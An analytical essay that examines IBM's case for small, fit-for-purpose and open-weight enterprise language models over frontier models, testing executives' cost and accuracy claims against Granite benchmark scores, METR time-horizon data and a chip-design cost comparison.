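# IBM's case for small, fit-for-purpose enterprise models over ever-larger frontier models

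## What IBM claims, and the case for frontier models

IBM is an American technology company that sells software, computer systems and consulting to other businesses. It builds language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but does not try to build the most powerful ones. Since 2023 its executives have argued that most business work goes better, or at least more cheaply, with smaller models chosen or tuned for a particular job, which IBM calls "fit-for-purpose" models. The opposing view is that a business should buy the most capable general model on the market and use it for nearly everything.

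A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. IBM's recent Granite language models have up to about 30 billion parameters, and "small" here means a model in that range. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most are very large and proprietary, so customers send requests to the developer's servers and pay by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word. Companies can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Open-weight models come in every size, and much of the confusion about IBM's position comes from treating "open" and "small" as the same thing.

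Training a model is a large upfront expense, and running it, called inference, costs money with every request. A company can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on examples from one task or domain. A developer can also make a small model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one. Size is an imprecise measure because in a "mixture of experts" design, only some of the parameters, the active ones, are used for each token. ITPro's *There is no law of computer science* gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but only 17 billion active at a time. It runs at roughly the speed of a small model but needs the memory of a large one.

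### Five claims, 2023 to 2025

IBM's executives tend to present their case as a single argument. It is really five, and they don't stand or fall together:

- Most business tasks are narrow, so a model needs only a narrow set of skills.
- Smaller models cost less to run.
- A company's private data adds more value than further general knowledge does.
- Companies can tune open models and run them in-house.
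- No one or two giant models will take the market.

Only the claims about narrow tasks and running costs are directly about size. A company could accept all the other claims and still run a very large model, as long as it was open.

Versions of all five were already circulating in May 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old and IBM launched watsonx, its platform for building, tuning and governing AI models. The main speaker was Dario Gil, then head of IBM Research, who has since left the company. Axios' *IBM's generative AI strike force* (2023) quotes Gil calling systems like ChatGPT "not ready for primetime" because they made up facts. In Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider at IBM Think*, an interview at IBM's annual conference, he said it was "flat out wrong" to expect one or two companies to own a model that everybody would use. As evidence he offered a coding assistant for Ansible,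 a Red Hat tool for automating the running of computer systems. He said its model was 35 times smaller than the equivalent Copilot model and performed better. This is a vendor's figure about its own product, but the example shows what the narrow-task claim means in practice, since a model that writes Ansible scripts needs to know very little else.

In 2023 IBM argued mostly for having many models. IBM Research's *Building a foundation for the future of AI models* (2023) favoured models tuned for specific uses over "one model to rule them all". Cox (2023), also writing for IBM, described a family of language and code models "of different sizes and architectures", reasoning that one size doesn't fit all. Gil's conference talk emphasised ownership. The blog post *IBM announces new foundation model capabilities* quotes the talk's closing advice to build models on your own data and under your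 own control, and not to "reduce your AI strategy to an API call", meaning a request to somebody else's model over the internet.

A year later, Gil said in the Think 2024 keynote (summarised in IBM Research's *The future of AI is open*, 2024) that developers had already trained on just about every piece of public data, while less than 1% of enterprise data had made it into any model. Gil urged companies to move that data into a model they owned. IBM had by then released 18 Granite models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Gil's conclusion doesn't follow from the data claim alone, because a company can also give a general model the relevant documents along with each question. This method, called retrieval, needs no tuning and works with a model of any size. The data claim is therefore a decent reason to care where the data goes, but a weaker reason to prefer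 a small model.

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive since 2020, focused the case on size and cost in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open model that it said rivalled OpenAI's o1 at far lower cost, and Krishna treated this as vindication. Goldman (2025), in *IBM's CEO touted DeepSeek AI as a validation of his strategy*, reported his remarks on that week's earnings call. Krishna said IBM had always thought it "technically and economically infeasible" for one or two extremely large models to dominate the market, and that shrinking a model could cut its costs by 90%. He argued that specialised models, for English only or for programming only, could therefore be much more efficient. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, so while it was evidence that an open model could be cheap and good, it provided little evidence about whether a small one could be.

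Krishna gave the fullest version of the argument to TIME a few days later. In *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*, he told Perrigo that "there will be a few very large models", each costing a couple of billion dollars or more to train, and thousands of smaller fit-for-purpose ones. The small models would use the large ones "for teaching", meaning distillation. This is a more modest claim than the slogans make, because the small models depend on someone continuing to build the large ones.

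In the same interview, Krishna said that the cost of running a model rises roughly with the square of its size, so a model of 1 trillion parameters costs 10,000 times as much to run as one of 10 billion, and that almost no business would pay that for a model only 1% better. But the square looks wrong for inference. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the cost rises roughly in proportion to active size, and the bigger model in Krishna's example would cost about 100 times as much. (The square is closer to a rule for training, since developers usually also train larger models on more text.) Krishna also said that a model ten times smaller saves "more than 90%", which is much closer to the 90% implied by the proportional rule than to the 99% implied by the square. Small models are still much cheaper per token under the proportional rule.

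The strongest statement about size came in Krishna's keynote at Think 2025. Companies should think about models of "three, eight, 13, 20 billion parameters, as opposed to 300 or 500", Krishna said, as reported by ITPro. Krishna repeated Gil's point about data, this time saying that 99% of enterprise data was "untouched by AI". On accuracy, Krishna told the audience to look at the leaderboards and said, "Smaller models are now more accurate than larger models." Taken literally, that was false. Some small models beat some larger ones, particularly older ones, on some tests, but small models are not more accurate in general. In Constellation Research's *IBM CEO Krishna: Now is the ROI stage of enterprise AI*, Krishna says IBM focuses on purpose-built models because it has chosen not to do any consumer AI.

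### From small models to open ones

By October 2026 Krishna was making a different argument, based on open weights rather than model size. He claimed that open-weight models were 90% as good as frontier models at 10% to 25% of the cost per token, according to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

Quality has also changed sides. In the TIME interview Krishna said that a generalist might do for someone content with answers that were 90% accurate, but that controlling a blast furnace called for a specialised model that was right every time. The small model was supposed to win on accuracy. In the 2026 version the open model is admittedly a little worse and wins on price. (A model that is "90% as good" as another is not the same thing as a model that is right 90% of the time, so the two statements don't contradict each other. They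 do recommend the cheaper model for opposite reasons.)

Krishna (2026) told business leaders in a November Fortune article, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna: rationing AI is a slow way to lose*, that highly capable open-weight models "can run on infrastructure you control", and that this was becoming essential to managing cost for a growing share of work. He argues that companies have more control over costs when they build efficiency into their own systems than when they rely on discounts, which a provider can revise. The article still uses "fit for purpose", but now to mean choosing the right model for each piece of work, whatever the model's size.

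Two weeks later, Krishna told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years, and he seemed to lean towards three. He expected large proprietary models to handle the other 20%. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) noted that the forecast covers tokens, not users, applications or revenue.

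The forecast isn't specific to small models either. A token from a 300-billion-parameter open-weight model counts towards the 80% just as one from a 3-billion-parameter Granite model does, so the forecast could come true even if hardly anyone used small models.

Krishna's own October figures also imply a wide gap between share of tokens and share of revenue. Suppose open-weight models handle 80 of every 100 tokens at 10% to 25% of the frontier price. If a frontier token costs 1 unit, the open tokens cost 8 to 20 units in total, and the proprietary tokens cost 20. The proprietary models would then take between half and about 70% of the money while handling a fifth of the tokens. This assumes that the price gap holds, which it may not. But the forecast of "80% of tokens" doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI and Anthropic are about to lose most of their business.

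### What IBM concedes, and what it sells

IBM's technical staff have been more careful than its keynote speakers. In IBM's own article on the 2025 release of Granite 4.0, Kate Soule, who leads product management for IBM's models, said some complex reasoning tasks will always "need much bigger models". She said the company was focusing on "bread-and-butter enterprise skills", not on topping a global leaderboard. The article presents Granite as a complement to frontier systems. In a multi-step agent task, the small model would follow instructions, look up documents and operate other software, and a larger model would do the difficult reasoning.

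Krishna's Fortune article places a similar limit on the claim about openness. After describing a chip-design test in which a proprietary model produced the better design at a higher price, Krishna wrote, "The lesson is not that every workload belongs on open models." So the official position, late in 2026, is a division of labour between models. The remaining dispute is over how much work each kind of model should do, and who can tell in advance which kind suits a given job.

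IBM has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, because it gives the Granite models away and sells the products around them. In a note on Krishna's article, Fortune discloses that IBM sells the "AI operating layer" the article recommends. Kovar (2026), in *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*, lists the parts as Krishna described them to financial analysts: Confluent for live business data, watsonx for software development and for coordinating agents, HashiCorp and Apptio for identity, policy and costs, and Red Hat for running it all across clouds and a customer's own machines. Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'*, put IBM's annual recurring revenue from AI at more than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

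A company that sends every request to one provider needs less of this than a company that runs dozens of models in several places. IBM can also earn money when its customers use a competitor's frontier model. VentureBeat's *IBM sees enterprise customers are using everything when it comes to AI* describes an IBM gateway that lets a customer switch between open models on its own machines and proprietary ones such as Google's Gemini. IBM's revenue therefore depends much more on how many models a customer runs, and where, than on how big they are. That may be why the move from "small" to "open" seems to have harmed IBM so little. IBM's commercial interest doesn't make its claims false, and frontier developers, who charge by the token for their own models, have an equally strong interest in the opposite case. These interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence.

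### The case for frontier models

In the TIME interview, Perrigo put the main objection to Krishna: the past decade of deep learning seems to show that developers get more out of AI systems by making them generalists than by specialising them. This is known as "the bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods backed by more computing power keep beating methods that have researchers' own expertise built in. When a developer releases a better general model, it is typically better at contracts, code, spreadsheets and customer emails all at once, without any work by the customer. A model that a company has tuned for contracts helps only with contracts.

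Krishna "politely" disagreed and gave the example of a blast furnace, where a model had "better have some idea of time-series analysis baked into it". This is a fair point about blast furnaces, but a system that predicts temperatures from sensor readings isn't doing a language model's work, and its success is little evidence of whether a small or a large language model should read insurance claims. Much office work is also broader than it looks. A customer's complaint may depend on a contract clause, a sum and a judgment about tone, and the employee who designed the system may have foreseen only one of these.

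Upkeep is another argument for general-purpose models, because a company with thousands of fit-for-purpose models has to test, secure, update and eventually retire each one. In the 2023 interview that Futurum Group published, Gil said "the job is never done", because new data arrives, companies decide to remove old data from the training set, and regulators change the rules. Gil saw this as a reason to buy governance software, but it is just as good a reason to have fewer models. On the October 2026 earnings call that Kovar covered, Krishna said customers' worries about managing "hundreds and thousands" of AI applications were a source of growth for IBM, and that growth comes from what customers spend on managing so many.

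A tuned model can also go out of date before it has paid for itself. In the 2024 keynote, Gil said that IBM's team needed 14 rounds of fine-tuning over nine months to teach its code models to translate COBOL, an old programming language still common in banks, into Java. A general model released in the ninth month might do the same job untuned. IBM answers that tuning has become much faster. Gil said that with a newer method, the team added better COBOL skills in one round that took a week. If so, a company can tune again whenever a better base model appears, though it would have to test the result each time. The objection also applies more to small models than to open ones. A large open-weight model is a generalist too, and its users also get the next release's improvements on every task, as long as somebody keeps publishing the weights.

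The argument from long tasks has the most measurement behind it. An AI agent given a big job works through many steps, and mistakes accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99%. Over 100 steps, if every step must succeed and the errors are independent, the weaker model finishes about 13% of its jobs ($0.98^{100}$) and the stronger one about 37% ($0.99^{100}$). Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so both would finish more jobs than this. Krishna asks whether a model that is "only 1% better" could be worth a much higher price, and the best reply is that it depends on how long the job is.

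METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this ability using a "time horizon". For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At four months per doubling, the horizon grows almost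 fivefold in nine months, the time IBM's team first spent on COBOL.

How far this carries over to ordinary business work is uncertain. The trend itself looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with what OpenAI and Google had reported about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons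 were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

METR's series also covers only frontier models, so it shows how fast the best models are improving but not how far behind them a model of Granite's size would be. Much of what businesses want from AI is short work, such as sorting emails or pulling dates out of invoices, and an extra day of time horizon helps very little with that. Long jobs are harder for IBM's case. Its plan would split them into short steps for a small model, but splitting the job and noticing when a step has gone wrong both take judgment. If the small model can't be trusted with either, a larger one has to supervise it, and the customer pays for both models.

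## Whether small models are good enough: the Granite results

A small model is usually worse at general tasks than a large one of the same age, so IBM's case depends on how well a company can adapt the small model to a particular job. The standard method is to fine-tune it on examples of the work. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for small models. The training takes only a few hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI.

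A company can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter. The best-known method is LoRA. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million parameters. LoRA trains two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original grid. Together, the thin grids have about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% as many as the original. One copy of the model can then serve several departments, each with its own adapter.

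Both methods need examples, and many companies don't have 10,000 good ones for each job. In distillation, a larger model generates them. InstructLab, an open-source project that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in 2024, makes this a repeatable process. Staff write a handful of sample questions and answers for each skill or document the model should learn. A "teacher" model generates many similar examples and filters out the bad ones, and the small "student" model trains on the rest.

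Krishna said that small models would use large ones "for teaching", and Granite's training data partly confirms it. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* breaks down the roughly 15 trillion tokens that those models trained on. By its percentages, IBM labels about 350 billion of them synthetic, a little over 2%. Another 280 billion or so are long chains of reasoning, which usually come from models too. IBM also had a language model grade the fine-tuning examples and reject any with invented facts. For Granite 4.2 the reliance looks heavier, since IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* reports 1 trillion tokens of synthetic code. (The two accounts fit together only if IBM counted much of that code under "code" in the first, or added it later.)

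IBM doesn't name the teacher or the judge in its 4.1 write-up, so readers can't tell how large they were. They needn't have been frontier models, since the original InstructLab experiments used Mixtral, an open model with about 47 billion parameters, as the teacher. By contrast, DeepSeek trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the outputs of its far larger R1. Large developers of proprietary models restrict what customers may train on those models' outputs, so the safest teacher for a business is probably a large open model. IBM's older claim about small models therefore relies on its newer claim about open models.

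### Granite 4.0 and its memory

IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025 in four versions. In *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann describe the largest, H-Small, as a mixture of experts with 32 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active on each token. H-Tiny has 7 billion, with 1 billion active. H-Micro and Micro have 3 billion each and use all of them on every token, which makes them "dense" models.

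The "H" stands for hybrid. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each new token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons, and the model must keep a record of every earlier token in memory. Mamba-2, a newer design, keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it as it reads. The summary loses detail, and Soule and Bergmann acknowledge in *IBM Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview* that transformers still do better at copying text, at long-context reasoning and at learning a task from examples in the prompt. This weakness matters for ordinary office work, such as copying an account number exactly. Granite 4.0's hybrid models use nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, to get most of the reduction in computation and memory while keeping some of attention's precision.

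As an illustration, take a model with 40 attention layers. Each layer has 8 "key-value heads", which store two lists of 128 numbers for every token. If each number takes 2 bytes and the text is 131,072 tokens long, one session needs

$$2 \times 40 \times 8 \times 128 \times 131{,}072 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 21.5 \text{ GB}.$$

If 36 of the 40 layers are Mamba-2 and only 4 use attention, the figure falls to about 2.1 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the summaries.

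The parameters take up the same space either way, about 16 GB for a model of 8 billion. With one long session, total memory falls by roughly half, from 37.5 GB to about 18 GB. With five sessions at once, it falls by 78%, from 123 GB to 27 GB. IBM's advertised saving of "over 70%" also applies to long inputs and several sessions at once, so a company that sorts short emails one at a time would save much less. In an internal IBM test that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, H-Tiny used 15 GB, a sixth of what the older Granite 3.3 8B needed.

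IBM then dropped the hybrid design. The language models in Granite 4.1 and 4.2 are ordinary dense transformers, and the illustration's 40 attention layers are from the current 8-billion-parameter model. A full-length session on that model takes more memory than its parameters do. IBM says the simpler design is easier to fine-tune and works with more systems. Those are good reasons, but the 70% saving doesn't apply to the models IBM now promotes.

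### What IBM's scores measure

IBM emphasised three tests when it released Granite 4.0. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. When Stanford University's HELM project ran it, H-Small beat every open-weight model except Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. This is the most convincing result in the release because an outside group did the testing. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model picks the right software function and fills in its inputs correctly. Soule and Bergmann report that H-Small kept pace with much larger open and closed models on version 3. They also report strong results on MTRAG, which IBM's own researchers built to test question-answering from retrieved documents over several turns of conversation, including questions that the documents can't answer.

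Granite 4.1 followed in April 2026, in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters (3B, 8B and 30B). IBM's main result was that the 8B matched or beat the 32-billion-parameter H-Small on tests including IFEval and BFCL v3. H-Small uses only 9 billion of its parameters at a time, so the two models do similar amounts of arithmetic per token, but the 8B needs only about 16 GB of memory to load, compared with about 64 GB for H-Small. Six months earlier, the 3-billion-parameter versions of Granite 4.0 had similarly beaten Granite 3.3 8B. Soule and Bergmann credited most of that improvement to better training and data.

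In IBM's own figures for Granite 4.1, the 8B model beats the 30B on two sets of maths problems, by 83.7 to 75.7 on GSM Symbolic and by 82.3 to 71.1 on the multilingual MGSM. IBM nevertheless writes that the 30B leads "across all benchmarks". On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the 30B scored 6.8. A model of this size stores few facts, so a business that wants factual answers has to build a good retrieval system around it.

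IBM promoted Granite 4.1 as a model that doesn't need to write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, which help with hard questions but take time and tokens. In IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*, Rameswar Panda, the key architect of the Granite language models, said that 4.1 offered "predictable latency, stable token usage, and lower operational cost". Four months later IBM released Granite 4.2, which reasons by default in all three sizes. IBM Research says it made the change because companies now want agents that complete tasks, and because a model handles ambiguous, many-step jobs more reliably if it plans first and catches its own mistakes.

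IBM had changed its mind about reasoning before. Granite 3.2 could already reason in February 2025, and IBM (2025) claimed that with extra computation its 8B version could rival GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics. For Granite 4.0, IBM planned separate reasoning models because it had found that reasoning and non-reasoning models each did better at their own work when kept apart. Users of 4.2 can turn reasoning down or off for a particular question. With reasoning on, the model is slower to respond. In *Granite 4.2 8B*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that the model took 36 seconds to start its answer, compared with a median of about 7 seconds for open models in its size class.

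IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), the official model card, gives scores for all three sizes. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Test | What the model has to do | 3B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Follow precise, unfamiliar instructions | 74.3 | 79.3 | 77.2 |
| BFCL v4 | Call software functions correctly | 52.4 | 52.4 | 61.4 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 54.8 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
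| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real code | – | 47.7 | 57.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete jobs at a command line | – | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| RULER 128K | Find and combine facts in a very long text | 55.3 | 71.4 | 81.4 |

The 3B model follows instructions almost as well as the 30B, as IBM's argument would predict. It does far worse with long texts, and IBM reports no coding-agent scores for it, having left it out of the training stage for that work. Some of the figures are questionable. On τ³-bench, a test of conversational agents, the model card lists the 3B at 45.8, while IBM's product page, *Granite*, lists it at 66.3. IBM may have averaged the results differently, but it doesn't explain the gap in either place.

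### Which rivals, and how far behind

Scores like these support IBM's claim about business work only if the comparison includes the models a business would otherwise buy. IBM Research compared Granite 4.1 with recent Gemma and Qwen models, which are also open, "with thinking disabled". That is fair for customers who need quick answers and would turn reasoning off anyway, but it doesn't show other customers how Granite compares with those models when reasoning is on.

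IBM's charts for Granite 4.2 compared the 3B model with Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and Gemma 4 E4B, and the 30B model with Gemma 4 31B and the much larger Nemotron 3 Super 120B. The charts included no frontier model. They also left out Qwen3.8-27B, a strong rival similar in size to the 30B model. *IBM releases Granite 4.2*, from the consultancy DataNorth AI, puts Qwen3.8-27B ahead of Granite on the same coding tests.

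Outside testers have got similar results to IBM's on the same tests. Opper's *Granite 4.2 30B*, which collects independent scores, lists the model at 64% on GPQA Diamond and 38% on SciCode, a scientific coding test. IBM reports 66.4% and 38.8%.

Granite 4.1 30B scores much lower on harder tests of the same skills. IBM reports an average of 89.7% on IFEval, but the model scored 44% on IFBench, whose instructions models are less likely to have been trained on, according to the Artificial Analysis results in Opper's *Granite 4.1 30B*. Likewise, it scored 73.7% on BFCL v3 but 42% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which requires an agent to resolve a phone customer's problem over a conversation, where mistakes can accumulate. Granite 4.2 scores 77% on IFBench by IBM's count, so at least some of this weakness was fixable without a bigger model.

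There is good evidence that small models are improving. Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an Intelligence Index. Design for Online's *Granite 4.0 H Small* (2026) gives that model a score of 10.8, and its *Granite 4.1 30B* gives the newer model 14.7, apparently on the same version of the index. But according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, GPT-5.2 led with 51 when that version of the index was released. Granite therefore gained about four points, while the older Granite model trailed GPT-5.2 by about forty, and frontier models have continued to improve.

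The gap is also wide on tests that resemble office work. GDP.pdf consists of professional questions about long documents with tables, charts and footnotes, and an answer earns credit only if it meets all of an expert's criteria. According to Opper, Granite 4.2 30B passed 2% of these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2%. Granite also scored 2% on AutomationBench, which The Code describes as 657 business workflows in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. That score is probably the most damaging, because IBM says 4.2 is for similar work.

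Small size accounts for much more of this gap than open weights do. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, an index score of 57, three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. On a later and harder version of the index, an open Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters scored 40 and the leaders scored 53. A company with the hardware to run such large models can therefore download one fairly close to the frontier. Krishna's claim that open models are 90% as good as frontier models is plausible for the largest open models on some tests, but Granite's scores don't support it.

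Some of the shortfall may be particular to Granite. The 4.2 8B scored 5 on the current index, while the median for open models of 4 to 40 billion parameters was 10, so a company that wants a small model may do better with somebody else's. (In Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 3B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* the 3B scores 9, well above the median for its size. The tests listed there are different, so this doesn't make it better than the 8B.)

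These hard tests don't prove IBM wrong either. The best model in the world fails two-thirds of GDP.pdf, so that test is a poor guide to whether a small model can do short, routine jobs. The scores are also for general Granite models, before any company has tuned them for a job. IBM's evidence is stronger for narrower jobs. Granite Speech 4.1, a 2-billion-parameter model that transcribes speech, is among the top models on a public leaderboard, with 5.3% of words wrong. IBM Research says that Australia's Royal Flying Doctor Service and an IBM team built a transcription tool on an earlier version because it handled aircraft noise far better than the commercial alternatives they tested. This supports the claim that a small specialized model can outperform its competitors at a narrow task, although transcribing speech requires less judgment than most office work.

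### The argument from agents

Belcak and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents, and because they work outside IBM, their paper is a useful check on IBM's argument. They define a small model more strictly, as one that runs on ordinary consumer hardware, which in 2025 meant under about 10 billion parameters. They argue that most of an agent's requests to its language model are for narrow, repetitive steps, such as reading a command or producing output for another program. Broad knowledge adds little to these steps, and a model that always produces the expected format is more useful for them than a versatile one that occasionally doesn't.

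They address the objection that, within a generation, larger models do better at nearly every language task. They reply that such comparisons leave out fine-tuning, and that an agent has already broken the problem into pieces simple enough for a small model. The point about fine-tuning is good. The second point has the same difficulty as IBM's plan for long jobs, because something has to divide the problem correctly. In the two designs they sketch, the problem is divided either by a large model or by code written in advance, and such code suits only a process that hardly varies.

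The paper cites published results for seven families of small models, two of them NVIDIA's own, as evidence that small models are capable enough. For example, Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools, and the largest SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years before. The SmolLM2 result suggests fast progress, but it compares a small model with older large ones, and a business choosing a model today can also buy a newer large one.

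Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated what share of their language-model requests specialised small models could reliably handle. The figures were about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They did not rerun the agents with small models, so they did not measure how many jobs would still succeed. The percentages also don't account for how difficult each request is. In MetaGPT, the requests they would at first leave to a large model include system design, planning and debugging, where a mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it.

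A later survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), also makes small models the default and keeps large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgment and combining long documents. That division is close to Soule's, and it works only if the system can identify the hard requests.

Belcak and colleagues outline a way for a company to find out whether small models are good enough for its work. The company runs its agent on a large model, records the requests and answers, removes sensitive data, and groups the requests by task. It then fine-tunes a small model for each group, partly on the large model's answers if needed, and repeats the process as the work changes. Since it has a record of how the large model handled these jobs, it could run the tuned models on the same ones and compare how many each model finishes. Neither their NVIDIA paper nor IBM's Granite releases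 include that comparison.

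## Whether cheaper models cost less per finished job

In October 2026 Krishna claimed that open-weight models were about 90% as good as frontier models at 10% to 25% of the cost per token. According to the headline of *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*, he asked why anyone would pay ten times as much. The answer depends on what the missing 10% is. Few businesses will care if the open model does every job a little less elegantly, but if it fails at one in ten of the jobs that a frontier model finishes, somebody has to find and redo those jobs, which can cost far more than the tokens did.

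Price per token also doesn't fully measure what the model itself costs. If a model costs a quarter as much per token but needs twice as many tokens, it saves half the money, not three-quarters.

### What "90% as good" could measure

The Artificial Analysis index is one possible yardstick. In July 2026, the open Kimi K3 scored 95% as high as Claude Fable 5 on it, but on the later and harder version the large Qwen3.8 model scored only 75% as high as the leaders. Krishna's 90% lies between the two, but a company can't work out from either ratio how many of its own jobs would fail. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models over time on any single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. Once every good model does well on a test, the gaps between models look small on it.

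Krishna's price claim is doubtful for the best open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the top open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. In another comparison, it puts an open model two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Both prices are above Krishna's range. Some open models surely cost 10% of the frontier price, but they may not be the ones that are 90% as good.

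A time lag is easier to interpret. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January. So if a proprietary model could do a job well in the summer of 2026, an open-weight model can probably do it by December. A company whose work was already going well that summer has little reason to keep paying for the newest model, but a company waiting for AI that can do a harder job may have good reason to.

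Mozilla estimates from METR's data on long tasks that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, which implies that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It concludes that either kind can handle tasks under eight hours. That seems too optimistic for tasks close to eight hours, since METR's usual time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time.

For routine work the gap may be very small. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business software company DevRev, said that open and frontier models had almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks in a benchmark DevRev built (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Many developers seem to agree. Gillin also reports that the open-weight share of tokens passing through Vercel, a service that connects applications to models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That makes Krishna's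 forecast of 80% less surprising, at least for customers like Vercel's.

All of this evidence is about open models, mostly very large ones. IBM's best-known cost claim for a small model is older. At a 2025 event, Ritika Gunnar, IBM's general manager for data and AI, said a financial institution had replaced GPT-4 with a fine-tuned Granite model and got "6% improved accuracy at 2% of the cost", according to partner content that The Information published. The example is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the client and task aren't named. It is also out of date. If the institution had been using the original GPT-4, from 2023, it was paying a very high price by 2025 standards. OpenAI had been selling GPT-4o mini since mid-2024 for 1% or less of GPT-4's list price per token, so the client could have made most of that saving without leaving OpenAI.

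### The chip-design test

Krishna's Fortune article describes a more recent test, in which the proprietary model did better. IBM used AI agents to redesign the hardware for a decoder, a circuit that identifies the frequent errors quantum computers make. An earlier IBM paper, whose abstract appears in Semiconductor Engineering's *An Exploration of Agent Scaling for HLS Design Space Exploration (IBM)*, explains the general approach. Agents split a design into parts, optimise each one separately, and then use a mathematical method to choose a promising combination. That paper used general-purpose coding agents with no special training in hardware.

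Krishna wrote that the agents used an open-weight model to produce a design 52 times as fast as the original, for $26 in inference costs. When they used a leading proprietary model, the design was 204 times as fast and inference cost $299 after discounts for cached data.

The open model cost $0.50 for each multiple of the original speed and the proprietary model about $1.47, so the open model was roughly three times better value by that measure. But a company designing a chip needs only one good design, and for another $273 the proprietary model produces one almost four times as fast as the open model's. That $273 is trivial compared with the cost of making a chip.

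The test also shows that "90% as good" means little unless the measure is specified. The open model's design was about 25% as fast as the proprietary model's. But it removed 98% of the original delay, compared with 99.5% for the proprietary model's design, so by that measure it was almost 99% as good.

IBM's *llm-d 1.0 Advances Open, Cost-Efficient AI Inference for Production Scale* (2026) reports 11.5 times lower inference cost than an all-proprietary setup. This appears to be the same test, since $299 divided by $26 is 11.5. The sentence with that figure omits the difference in quality, which Krishna's article reports.

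Krishna concluded that a company should use the $26 run while exploring hundreds of early candidates and pay for the $299 run when it finalises the chip. For 300 candidates, the cheap runs would cost $7,800 and the expensive ones $89,700. The advice is sensible if the cheap model ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as the expensive one would. If it doesn't, the company could discard its best candidate early, and a single comparison isn't enough to rule that out.

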